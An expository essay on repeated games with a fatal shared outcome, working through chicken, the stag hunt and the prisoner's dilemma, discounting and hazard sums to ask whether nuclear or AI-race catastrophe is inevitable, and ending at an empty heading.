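# Repeated Games with Mutual Risk of Death: Will States Avoid Catastrophic Technologies?

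## The two games and what repetition does to a small risk

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some of its models describe players who repeatedly face the same decision and know that a single bad round can kill them all. States with large nuclear arsenals, for example, face repeated crises, any of which could turn into a war that destroys both sides. When a crisis ends peacefully, the weapons are still there for the next one. Races to develop advanced AI may have a similar structure, and a few recent models treat them that way.

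These models are used to study how often, if at all, to expect catastrophe in the long run. The answers range from near certainty, given enough time, to a risk that stays close to zero as long as the players care about their future. The result depends largely on the kind of game. In a coordination game, of which the stag hunt is the usual example, each player does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or attack. In an anti-coordination game, usually illustrated by chicken, each does best by choosing the opposite of the other, so a player should stand firm if it expects its rival to back down, and back down if it expects its rival to stand firm.

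### Chicken and the idea of an equilibrium

A game has players, a set of choices for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that shows how much a player likes an outcome. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the player choosing the column.

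| Chicken | Other side yields | Other side stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Stand firm | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Chicken has two that are easy to see, in which one side stands firm and the other yields. The side that yields would rather be in the other's place, but while its rival stands firm, it gets 1 by yielding and 0 by standing firm too.

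The third equilibrium matters most for what follows. Suppose the other side stands firm with probability q. The expected payoff of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Standing firm brings 3 if the other side yields and 0 if it does not, so its expected payoff is 3(1−q). Yielding brings 2 if the other side yields and 1 if it does not, so its expected payoff is 2(1−q) + q, or 2 − q. The two are equal at q = 1/2. If each side stands firm half the time, neither can gain by doing anything else. This is a mixed equilibrium, one in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Both then stand firm, and crash, in a quarter of all plays. It is more natural to read q as a measure of how unsure each side is about what the other will do, since leaders presumably do not choose at random in a crisis.

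A worse crash makes both sides more careful. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, works through a crisis game in which the status quo is worth 0, winning 1, giving in −1 and war −5. Each side then escalates with probability 1/5. The status quo survives 64% of the time, one side gives in 32% of the time, and war comes 4% of the time. Among the cases where at least one side escalates, about 11% end in war. Slantchev stresses that nobody in this story has blundered: the war was the worst outcome for both, and yet each side's gamble was sound when it made it. The general rule for a symmetric game of chicken is

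q = (win − tie) / [(win − tie) + (lose − crash)]

where the words stand for the payoffs of the four outcomes. The top line is what a player gains by exploiting a rival who yields. The second bracket is what a player saves by yielding to a rival who does not. With the numbers in the table this gives 1/(1+1), and with Slantchev's it gives 1/(1+4).

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Swapping the two lowest payoffs in chicken produces a different game, and the most famous one.

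| Prisoner's dilemma | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The worst outcome is now to be the only one who cooperates. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (3 rather than 2 if it cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if it defects), so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2. No mixed equilibrium exists, because a player who always prefers one choice has no reason to randomise. People often describe arms races this way because they think each side would rather arm whether or not the other does.

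The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each side prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage of the other side's restraint. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A nuclear version needs two assumptions. The first is that each side has a second strike, meaning that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. The second is that a side can destroy part of the other's force by striking first, so war is slightly less damaging for a side that has struck first than for one that has waited.

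| Strike game | Other side refrains | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| Strike | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A government does better to refrain against a peaceful rival, because refraining yields 0 and striking yields −2. But if it is sure an attack is coming, it would rather strike (−4) than wait (−5). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both sides refrain and one in which both strike. Which choice is better depends on the probability s that the other side will strike. The expected payoff is −5s from refraining and −2(1−s) − 4s = −2 − 2s from striking, so refraining is better when s is below 2/3.

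That is a fairly comfortable margin, but it depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a stag hunt in which a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, so a hunter should go for the stag only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant when its strategy is the better bet for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to choose either option. Hunting hare is risk-dominant in the Encyclopedia's example. Slantchev treats mutual escalation as the risk-dominant outcome of the stag hunt in general, which is too strong. In the strike game, at even odds, the average loss is 2.5 from refraining and 3 from striking. If going first destroyed more of the other side's force, striking would become the better choice at a lower probability of attack. If it destroyed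 nothing, a government would have no reason to strike even when it expected an attack.

### Repetition and the discount factor

Governments play these games repeatedly. To add up payoffs over many rounds, game theorists use a discount factor, a number d between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth d now, the one after that is worth d², and so on. A payoff of 1 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1−d). This is 20 when d is 0.95 and 100 when d is 0.99, so a small difference in d near 1 means a large difference in patience.

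The discount factor can also be read as the probability that there will be another round. John Nash pointed this out when commenting on one of the first prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's comments also described a strategy later named grim, which cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects forever. Against a player using grim, steady cooperation earns 2 a round, or 2/(1−d) in total. Defecting earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + d/(1−d). With the payoffs in the table, cooperation does at least as well as defection whenever d is at least 1/2. Repetition can thus make cooperation an equilibrium in a game whose only equilibrium, when played once, is mutual defection.

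It has a less welcome effect on small risks. The hazard is the probability of catastrophe in one round, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is p in every round, the probability of surviving n rounds is

(1−p)ⁿ

If the chance of catastrophe in each round, p, is 1%, the chance of surviving 10 rounds is about 90%, 100 rounds about 37%, and 500 rounds less than 1%. The half-life, the point at which the chance of having survived falls to 50%, is about 69 rounds. If p is 0.1%, it is about 693. The average wait for the catastrophe is 1/p, or 100 rounds when p is 1%, which is longer than the half-life because a few games last a very long time. The number of rounds follows a geometric distribution, as *Game theory in biology* notes for contests with a fixed chance of continuing. Surviving many rounds does not change the risk in the next one. These figures assume that p stays constant.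 If it falls fast enough over time, the chance of surviving indefinitely can stay above zero.

### A crash that ends the game

Ordinary repeated chicken does not work as a model of nuclear war, because players who crash receive 0 and then play again. The model needs an absorbing state. Under the definition used in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014), once play reaches such a state, it stays there forever and the payoff no longer depends on what anyone does. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, define an absorbing game as one with a single non-absorbing state. Chicken with a fatal crash fits this definition because it has one live state, in which the two sides keep meeting, and one dead state.

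In other models, the players can die separately. In *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023), either duellist or both may die, and in the biological games of *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, an animal whose partner has died must continue alone. In *Repeated Games with Mutual Risk of Death*, the crash always kills both players, so neither can profit from the other's destruction.

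Making the crash absorbing changes how a modeller chooses its payoff. In a single round, the modeller has to pick a number for disaster, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Slantchev picks −5, and other textbook versions of chicken use −1000. In the repeated game, the crash can have a payoff of 0, because players who crash lose the value of all later rounds. How much they lose depends on how patient they are and how safely they expect to play in future, since a future full of dangerous crises is worth less. That loss also affects how safely they play, so the two have to be worked out together.

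### Chicken with death, worked through

Take the chicken table above and let a crash end everything at 0. Look for an equilibrium that is stationary, meaning that each side uses the same probabilities in every round whatever has happened before. Let V be the value to a player of being alive at the start of a round. A player who comes through the round alive takes dV, the discounted value of the future, on top of the round's payoff:

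| Chicken with death | Other side yields | Other side stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 + dV | 1 + dV |
| Stand firm | 3 + dV | 0 |

(The table gives only the row player's payoffs, since the game is symmetric.) The rule for mixing in chicken still applies. Winning beats a tie by 1, as before, but losing now beats crashing by 1 + dV. So each side stands firm with probability

q = 1 / (2 + dV)

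What is V? A player who is willing to mix gets the same from either choice, so it is enough to work out the value of yielding, which never leads to a crash. Yielding brings 2 − q on average in this round and then the future, so V = 2 − q + dV, or V = (2−q)/(1−d). Putting this into the expression for q and clearing the fraction gives

d·q² − 2q + (1−d) = 0

Only one of the two solutions lies between 0 and 1: q = [1 − √(1 − d(1−d))]/d. For d = 0.95, the square root is about 0.97596, so q is 0.02404/0.95, or about 2.5%. A crash happens when both sides stand firm. The probability of this is q², or about 0.064% per round, so the average wait for a crash is 1/q², or about 1,560 rounds. For d = 0.99, q is about 0.5% and the average wait is about 39,800 rounds.

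*Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (Murhekar and Sharma, 2023) provides another way to calculate V. It studies games that end when both players pick the same action, and it sets a player's total payoff equal to one round's average payoff plus the chance of survival times the same total. With discounting, and with both sides mixing, that gives V = 2(1−q²) + d(1−q²)V. At d = 0.95, V is about 39.49, which matches the result from (2−q)/(1−d). Two players who always yielded would each get 40.

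| Discount factor | Future at stake (dV) | Chance each side stands firm | Hazard per round | Average rounds to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 27% | 7.2% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 17.5 | 5.1% | 0.26% | 380 |
| 0.95 | 37.5 | 2.5% | 0.064% | 1,560 |
| 0.99 | 197.5 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 39,800 |

The first row is the one-shot game, where nobody cares about the future. At d = 0.95, the fear of losing the future makes the hazard about 390 times smaller than in that game. When d is close to 1, q is close to (1−d)/2. Because a crash takes both players, the average wait for one grows with the square of the players' horizon, so a horizon five times as long makes the wait about 25 times as long.

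The hazard never reaches zero, however, for any d below 1. In *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2025), a finite penalty for failure is enough to make every player avoid every risky action, but that result assumes that each risky action carries at least some minimum probability of disaster. Standing firm in chicken has no such minimum, because its danger is exactly the chance that the other side stands firm too. The more both sides fear a crash, the smaller that chance becomes and the safer it looks to stand firm. The lower risk almost exactly offsets the larger loss. At d = 0.95, a player who stands firm runs a 2.5% risk of losing a future worth 37.5, an expected loss of about 0.95. At d = 0.99, the player runs a 0.5% risk of losing 197.5, an expected loss of about 0.99.

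The value of life between crises also matters. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs changes nothing in a one-shot game, but in the repeated game only the three outcomes that leave the players alive would get the addition. Suppose a round is worth 20 when both yield, 21 to a winner and 19 to a loser, so that the prize in a crisis is small compared with the benefits of being alive. At d = 0.95, q then drops to about 0.25% and the average wait rises to about 160,000 rounds. The average wait of 1,560 rounds assumes that winning a crisis is worth 1.5 times as much as a peaceful round, and it is not an estimate for actual states.

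The long-run frequency of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the discount factor d is a discount on payoffs or a probability of continuing. If d = 0.95 expresses impatience and the hazard is constant, the rivalry continues until it eventually ends in a crash. If d = 0.95 means that the rivalry has a 5% chance per round of ending for some outside reason, the probability that the two sides ever crash is about 1.3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the choice between these readings makes little mathematical difference, which is right for the players' incentives, since they behave the same way in both cases.

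In the mixed equilibrium, each side stands firm with the probability that leaves the other side indifferent, so this probability depends on the other side's payoffs and patience, not its own. Slantchev points this out in the one-shot game, where raising one player's prize for victory makes the opponent more likely to escalate. The result is stranger when the game includes death. If one side has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.99, the patient side stands firm 2.5% of the time and the impatient side 0.5%, even though the patient side has about five times as much future to lose. The mathematics is correct, but it is hard to believe that governments behave like this, which is a reason to hesitate before treating the equilibrium as a forecast.

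### More than one way to play

There are still reasons to take the mixed equilibrium seriously. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) credits Fink (1964) and Takahashi (1964) with the result that every discounted absorbing game has a stationary equilibrium. In chicken with death, the mixed equilibrium is the only stationary one in which both sides use the same strategy. If both always yielded, either could gain the extra point by standing firm, and if both always stood firm, either would do better by yielding. The mixed equilibrium therefore seems the natural starting point for two evenly matched rivals with no shared history and no agreed way to decide who yields.

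But stationary strategies ignore the history between states. Murhekar and Sharma prove that in the zero-sum version of their collision games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an observer could not tell one equilibrium from another by watching the players act. Chicken is not zero-sum, since both sides want to avoid a crash, and its equilibria can look different to an observer. In one equilibrium, one side always stands firm, the other always yields, and they never crash. Rivals who react to each other's past conduct have further ways to avoid a crash. Models of AI development can also have more than one equilibrium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that share the risk of a disaster if their systems advance faster than safety does. They find that over a middle range of conditions, racing and holding back are both equilibria.

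With the same payoffs and patience, chicken with death has an equilibrium in which catastrophe occurs after about 1,560 crises on average and another in which it never occurs. Which of these will states play?

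## The view that catastrophe is only a matter of time

One view is that how states play hardly matters, because even the safer strategies leave some risk in every crisis, and a risk that never goes away will eventually lead to catastrophe. Bertrand Russell, C. P. Snow and Martin Hellman all reached roughly this conclusion about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, though for different reasons, some better than others.

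### From chicken to roulette

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Russell (1959) compared governments that practised brinkmanship to the two drivers in a game of chicken. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side yield. Russell wrote that statesmen might get away with it a few times, but sooner or later they would find loss of face "more dreadful than nuclear annihilation", and neither side would swerve.

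Russell's argument relies on a change in the payoffs, not on bad luck. He predicts that if humiliation comes to feel worse than death, the two lowest payoffs in chicken will swap and the game will become a prisoner's dilemma. If two governments felt this way, neither would back down in their next crisis, and the result would be catastrophe. It is doubtful that governments would come to feel this way, but Ken Coates, who wrote a foreword to a later edition of Russell's book, offers some support for the idea. He says that after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed down over Cuba in 1962, his government decided it needed an enormous nuclear force to avoid another such retreat. This suggests that one retreat may make the next one harder, but it is weak evidence that a government would prefer death to humiliation.

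Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, made a statistical argument in his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He told scientists that they knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He expected this to happen within ten years at most unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear arms, starting with a halt to tests. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) recalls the speech as a forecast of nuclear war, but Snow claimed only that some bombs would explode.

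Even that did not happen. No nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Snow's statistical point is still correct, because a rare event becomes likely if it has enough chances to occur. How long that takes depends on how likely the event is each time, and Snow had no estimate of that.

The engineer Martin Hellman gave the argument its best-known form in *Nuclear War*, an essay from the 1980s. Someone who plays Russian roulette every day with a six-chambered revolver will probably be dead within a week. With 600 chambers, the player lives a hundred times as long on average and might last several years, but still has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month. The extra chambers mean that death is "merely delayed".

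In Hellman's "nuclear roulette", the Cuban missile crisis was a pull of the trigger on a gun with only two or three chambers, because President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Lesser dangers are like guns with more chambers, but they happen far more often. Hellman counted every regional war in which the superpowers backed different sides, every equipment failure, such as the Soviet cruise missile that strayed over Norway and Finland in December 1984, and false alarms. The United States had 3,703 low-level false alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Hellman thought that halving the arsenals would not prevent catastrophe, and neither would abolishing them, because states would still know how to build bombs and a war would give them a strong reason to do so.

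An obvious objection is that the danger varies a great deal from year to year. Hellman accepts this in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a much later book chapter. He thinks the worst month of the missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk in sixty-six years of nuclear deterrence. But nobody knows when the next such month will come, so he uses a constant average for the future. That is reasonable if the risk varies randomly around a steady level, since the chance of survival then shrinks just as it would under a constant risk, but it is a mistake if the level itself is falling.

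The argument still has supporters. In 2026 David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, told Tia Ghose, in *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, that people have about 35 years left, based on his rough guess of a 2% risk of nuclear war a year. At that rate, the chance of war reaches one half after about 35 years, and the average wait is 50 years. Gross wants governments to start talking to each other again. But John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, was so certain that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war that he recommended that the United States strike first, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. In the strike game, a government that is sure it will be attacked does better to strike first, so a widespread belief that war is inevitable could help to cause it.

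### War after a peace of any length

Snow and Hellman take the risk as given, whereas *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) derives it from the choices of two rational countries. In each period, both countries simultaneously divide their resources between arms and consumption. Each then sees the other's arms and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they start the next period with new resources and no arms. War ends the game, as a crash does in chicken with death, but here one side wins and takes part of the loser's future resources. Both sides pay the cost of fighting.

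In one example, each country receives resources X per period and has a discount factor of 1/2, which makes all its future resources worth X today. Its chance of winning a war is its share of the two countries' total arms. The winner gets half of what the loser would have had, and the other half is wasted. The result depends on c, the cost of war to each side.

| Cost of war | What happens in equilibrium |
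|---|---|
| Above X/2 | Neither country arms, and peace lasts for ever |
| Between X/8 and X/2 | Both countries randomise over how much to arm, and war has a probability between 0 and 1 in every period |
| Below X/8 | Both countries arm heavily and fight at once |

In the top row, no country has a reason to start a war that costs more than X/2, because even a certain victory over an unarmed neighbour gains it only that much. In the bottom row, each country spends 3X/8 on arms because it expects the other to do the same. War then costs little enough that both would rather fight once than keep paying for arms in every later period.

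In the middle row, no fixed level of arms is stable. If both countries are sure to arm heavily, each will trim its spending a little, because war between two strong countries is too damaging to be worth starting and a small cut wouldn't provoke an attack. If both are sure to arm lightly, either could gain by arming heavily and attacking. Each country therefore has to keep its level of arms unpredictable to the other.

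Jackson and Morelli prove that three types of arms level must appear in any symmetric equilibrium of this kind. "Doves" arm lightly and are sometimes attacked. "Hawks" arm heavily and sometimes attack. "Deterrents" arm enough to put off some of the attackers, although a country that expected to meet only weaker opponents would choose a different level. There must be deterrents because a mix of only hawks and doves could not be an equilibrium. Being a hawk would have to be at least as good as being a dove against a dove, and it would be better against a hawk, because two hawks do not fight. Every country would therefore choose to be a hawk.

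War breaks out when a hawk meets a dove. Suppose there is only one level of each type, and each country has a 10% chance of being a hawk and a 10% chance of being a dove. The chance of war is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2% per period. Jackson and Morelli consider only equilibria in which countries ignore the past when they choose their arms, so the chance of war is the same after a century of peace as at the start, and peace can last any length of time.

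This is a better argument than roulette because it explains why the risk persists. At any level of arms that made peace certain, one side would gain by changing its level. But the argument depends on the details of the model. Jackson and Morelli contrast theirs with one Robert Powell published in 1993, in which countries take turns adjusting their arms. Each knows that the other can respond before it can adjust again, and the result is a permanent stalemate without war. In the example above, the middle range also narrows as countries become more patient, and it disappears when the discount factor reaches 2/3. Beyond that point, there is always an equilibrium with either immediate war or unarmed peace, unless extra arms do less to improve the chance of winning.

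It is also unclear where nuclear weapons belong in the table, because the model's cost of war is the same whether or not the loser was armed. In a nuclear war, most of the harm to each side would come from the other side's arsenal, so an attacker might suffer little against a disarmed rival but be ruined by an armed one. Unarmed peace would be much less secure under those conditions, which the model does not cover. Nuclear war is so destructive that it seems to belong in the top row, but the equilibrium with perpetual peace that the model has there may not apply.

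Jackson and Morelli also compare their theory with data on wars between 1816 and 2000. In an extended version of the model, countries can sometimes sign a binding settlement after arming. As settlements become more likely in this model, disputes become more common but wars become rarer. The data show both trends. However, the fall in wars per country is weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the trend line explains about 7% of the variation. If the fall is real, the hazard has not been constant over those two centuries, and it no longer follows that war is certain in the end.

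### When small risks add up to certainty

There is an exact condition for this. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the hazards in successive years. The probability of surviving for ever is

(1−p₁)(1−p₂)(1−p₃)…

If no single hazard equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Because 1−p is never larger than e^(−p), the chance of survival is at most e^(−sum), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, only finitely many hazards can be larger than 1/2, and these leave some chance of survival because none equals 1. The rest also leave some chance, because 1−p is at least e^(−2p) when p is 1/2 or less. When all the hazards are small, the chance of surviving for ever is close to e^(−sum).

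A constant hazard has an infinite sum, however small it is, which is Hellman's result. But survival is possible even if the hazard never reaches zero. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) studied a yearly probability of war that falls over time. If it falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting level. The hazards then sum to the starting hazard divided by that proportion. The table shows results for a hazard that starts at 2%.

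| Yearly fall in the hazard | Sum of all hazards | Catastrophe within 50 years | Catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 2% | 1 | 47% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 31% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

When the hazard falls by 5% a year, nearly all the danger comes in the first 50 years, and anyone who survives them is fairly safe. When it falls by only 1% a year, the first 50 years are not much safer than if it didn't fall at all.

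Avenhaus and colleagues also found that catastrophe becomes certain if the yearly reductions in the hazard shrink at a constant rate. Suppose that the 2% hazard falls by 5% in the first year, and that each year's percentage reduction is a tenth smaller than the last. The hazard then never drops below about 1.2%, so the yearly hazards add up to infinity. Hellman was also right that halving the arsenals once would not let states avoid nuclear war for ever, even if it halved the risk, because the lower risk would still recur every year.

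Even a mathematically certain catastrophe can be a very long way off. If the hazard is 2% divided by the number of the year, it is 2% in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.02% in the hundredth. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years is about 75%, and the half-life is about 600 trillion years. Most people would presumably prefer this to a 2% hazard that falls by 1% a year, under which catastrophe is not certain but has a 55% chance of happening within 50 years. Whether the sum is finite determines whether catastrophe is inevitable, but it is a poor guide to how much danger anyone is in.

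### Loaded dice

Nye objects that the outcome of one crisis can change the odds in the next, so crises are more like throws of loaded dice than independent tosses of a coin. He argues, for example, that war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. The missile crisis had frightened the leaders on both sides, and they had learned from it.

He is surely right about that, but the inevitability argument doesn't need independence. Each hazard in the product above is the probability of catastrophe given that the world has survived so far and given whatever people have learned, so the formula works for loaded dice as well as for coins. Learning can lower the hazards, but indefinite survival is possible only if they keep falling fast enough. Experience can also raise them. Russell thought that repeated crises would make leaders less willing to yield, and the Soviet build-up after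 Cuba shows that leaders can draw more than one lesson from a frightening crisis.

Nye also allows that a purely accidental war might fit the coin model, but adds that such wars are rare and might stay limited. If even a small part of the risk is like this and never shrinks, the sum of the hazards is infinite. At a constant risk of 0.01% a year, the chance that a catastrophe has happened reaches 50% after about 6,900 years.

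Nye concedes too much to his opponents when he repeats their point that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. It wouldn't, but a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to only 2% for all time. He also repeats their claim that a 1% chance of war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure is about 87%, and reaching 99% would take about 18,000 years. He does better with a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the one before, the total for all time is about 5%. Nye thinks people can live moral lives with that probability.

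However, Garwin's schedule is very demanding, because it requires the risk of nuclear war to fall to about one in seven million a year after 50 years. If progress stopped after ten years, the risk would stay at about 0.1% a year, and the chance of avoiding nuclear war would halve roughly every 650 years from then on.

Nye's stronger reply is that people today owe future generations a high chance of survival rather than the absence of all risk, and that in 8,000 years humans may have more pressing concerns than nuclear war. This is a good answer to the worry that the hazards have an infinite sum, but it does not answer Hellman's more practical claim that the small risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" within a century. For that to be true, the hazard would have to be about 2.3% a year if "virtually inevitable" means 90%, or 4.5% if it means 99%. At 1% a year, the order of magnitude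 that Hellman later settled on, the chance of nuclear war within a century is about 63%, which is well short of inevitable but more than twelve times the 5% that Nye is prepared to accept for all time.

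## The view that self-interest can keep the risk near zero

Hellman and Nye disagree about how fast the risk of nuclear war could fall, but both assume some risk every year. Many game theorists would question that assumption. If two states expect to face each other in repeated crises and care about the future, each can have a selfish reason to back down every time, and if both always do, they never go to nuclear war.

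### The folk theorem

This reasoning comes from the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published a proof. Aumann (2005) says in *War and Peace*, his Nobel lecture in economics, that repetition enables cooperation. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most that player can secure whatever the other side does. In chicken this is 1, because a player can always yield. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them more than their guaranteed payoff on average can be an equilibrium of the game repeated forever.

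The threat of punishment sustains the pattern. In Aumann's example, Rowena can split some money evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or take 100 and leave him 1. Colin can cancel the split, leaving both with nothing. If they play once, Rowena takes the 100 and Colin accepts his 1. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to cancel every future split if she takes the 100 even once. Taking it would then gain her 90 now and lose her 10 in every later year, so the threat works if her discount factor is at least 0.9. Colin is using a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other breaks the pattern and then punishes. Grim, the strategy that Nash described for the prisoner's dilemma, is another example. Aumann compares Colin's threat to mutual assured destruction.

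Colin would not want to carry out this threat, however. Each time he cancelled a greedy split, he would give up the 1 he could have had, so Rowena might not believe him. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect if the players' strategies would still be an equilibrium from any point that play could reach, including one where someone has to carry out a threat. In Aumann's solution, Colin punishes Rowena only until her greed has stopped being profitable, and Rowena punishes Colin if he fails to punish her. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1976 that this works in general for players who do not discount the future at all. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to any two players who discount the future only a little.

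### A credible threat in chicken

In chicken with death, a simpler threat will do. Suppose that both sides yield in every crisis until one of them stands firm. From then on, the offender must always yield and the other side always stands firm. A side that breaks the pattern gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + d/(1−d) in total. A side that keeps to it gets 2/(1−d). Neither gains by breaking it when

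2/(1−d) ≥ 3 + d/(1−d)

which is true whenever d is at least 1/2. This is the same threshold as for grim in the prisoner's dilemma, because in both games the offender gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round.

The threat is credible because the punishment repeats one of chicken's two obvious equilibria, so neither state has to act against its own interest to carry it out. If the victim is sure to stand firm, the offender gets 1 and keeps its future payoffs by yielding, but gets 0 and loses them by standing firm. The victim gets 3 a round instead of the 2 it got before.

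The punishment in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof would be fatal in chicken. After any offence, both players spend a fixed number of rounds doing whatever hurts the other most, then go back to cooperating. In chicken, that means standing firm, so both sides would crash and could not return to cooperation. The folk theorem therefore carries over to games that can kill the players only if the game has a punishment that both sides can survive, as chicken does.

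With this threat in place, two sides with a discount factor of 0.95 never crash. In the mixed equilibrium, the same two sides with the same payoffs crash after about 1,560 rounds on average.

But the folk theorem allows so many patterns that it is a poor guide to which of these will happen. The two sides could take turns yielding, for example, or one could yield nearly every time. States might also follow the advice that Ward (1987), in *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness*, reports from the literature on repeated two-player chicken, which is to commit to standing firm and stick to it, so that the other side learns to yield. If a side that takes this advice meets one that uses the trigger strategy, the tough side stands firm in the first round, its rival starts the punishment in the second, and they crash because the tough side refuses to accept it. Ward himself finds that with more than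 two players, or with degrees of cooperation, a reputation for toughness can make others less willing to cooperate.

Aumann concludes from the theory that keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock prevented a war between the superpowers, and that disarming would have caused one. The theorem shows that threats can make peace an equilibrium among patient players, but it does not establish his conclusion, because whether these particular threats were necessary is a question about history.

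### When players make mistakes

Now suppose that each side, when it means to yield, stands firm by mistake 1% of the time, independently of the other. While both are trying to yield, they crash only if both make a mistake in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds. During a punishment, one side is standing firm on purpose, so a single mistake by the other causes a crash, which happens about once in 100 rounds.

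One side or the other will also stand firm by mistake about once in 50 rounds, and under the trigger strategy the punishment that follows never ends. The average wait for a crash is therefore only about 150 rounds, with 50 until the first mistake and 100 more until the fatal one. Nearly all of this danger comes from carrying out the punishment, though the threat of it removed all the danger when nobody made mistakes. The wait is ten times longer in the mixed equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.95, where the players can allow for accidents by choosing to stand firm less often.

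The obvious remedy is to forgive. After an offence, the offender yields for a fixed number of rounds while its opponent stands firm, and then both sides go back to yielding.

| Length of punishment | Average rounds to a crash |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 10,000 |
| 1 round | 3,400 |
| 2 rounds | 2,100 |
| 10 rounds | 600 |
| For ever | 150 |

The punishment still has to be long enough to deter. If nobody made mistakes, one round of punishment would not quite be enough, because the offender would gain 1 now and lose 1 in the next round, and the later loss counts for slightly less. Two rounds would be enough if d + d² is at least 1, which is true when d is about 0.62 or more.

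Mistakes make a shorter punishment possible. At a discount factor of 0.95, one round of punishment is enough if each side makes mistakes 1% of the time. A side that stands firm on purpose runs a 1% risk that its rival will stand firm by accident in the same round, and another 1% risk that it will make a mistake itself while it is being punished. Its future is worth about 38 points, so each risk lowers its expected payoff by nearly 0.4. These losses, plus the point it loses in the punishment round, are larger than the gain from standing firm.

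When the discount factor is above about 0.98, the two sides need no threats. They value the future so much that a 1% chance of a rival's accident deters either side from standing firm. It also deters a victim from punishing an offender, since punishment carries the same risk for the same small gain. Both sides do best to let offences pass, and they crash once in 10,000 rounds.

If e is the chance of a mistake and the punishment lasts a small number of rounds, k, the hazard is roughly

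(1 + 2k)e²

With a two-round punishment, cutting the mistake rate from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the average wait for a crash about a hundredfold, to some 200,000 rounds. With permanent punishment, the same cut lengthens the wait only tenfold, to about 1,500 rounds. This seems to me the best argument that self-interest can keep the risk near zero, because it requires players only to make few mistakes and forgive quickly, not to be perfect.

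It does require their mistakes to be independent. If one false alarm can mislead both sides, or if a blunder by one makes the other more likely to blunder, double mistakes will be much more common. Suppose each side still errs 1% of the time, but when one errs, there is a 10% chance that the other does too. Mutual yielding then ends in a crash once in 1,000 rounds instead of once in 10,000. The two sides must also agree on who is punishing whom, because if each thinks the other offended first, both will stand firm. Unless the rate of mistakes falls over time, catastrophe is still certain eventually.

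### The war that did not come

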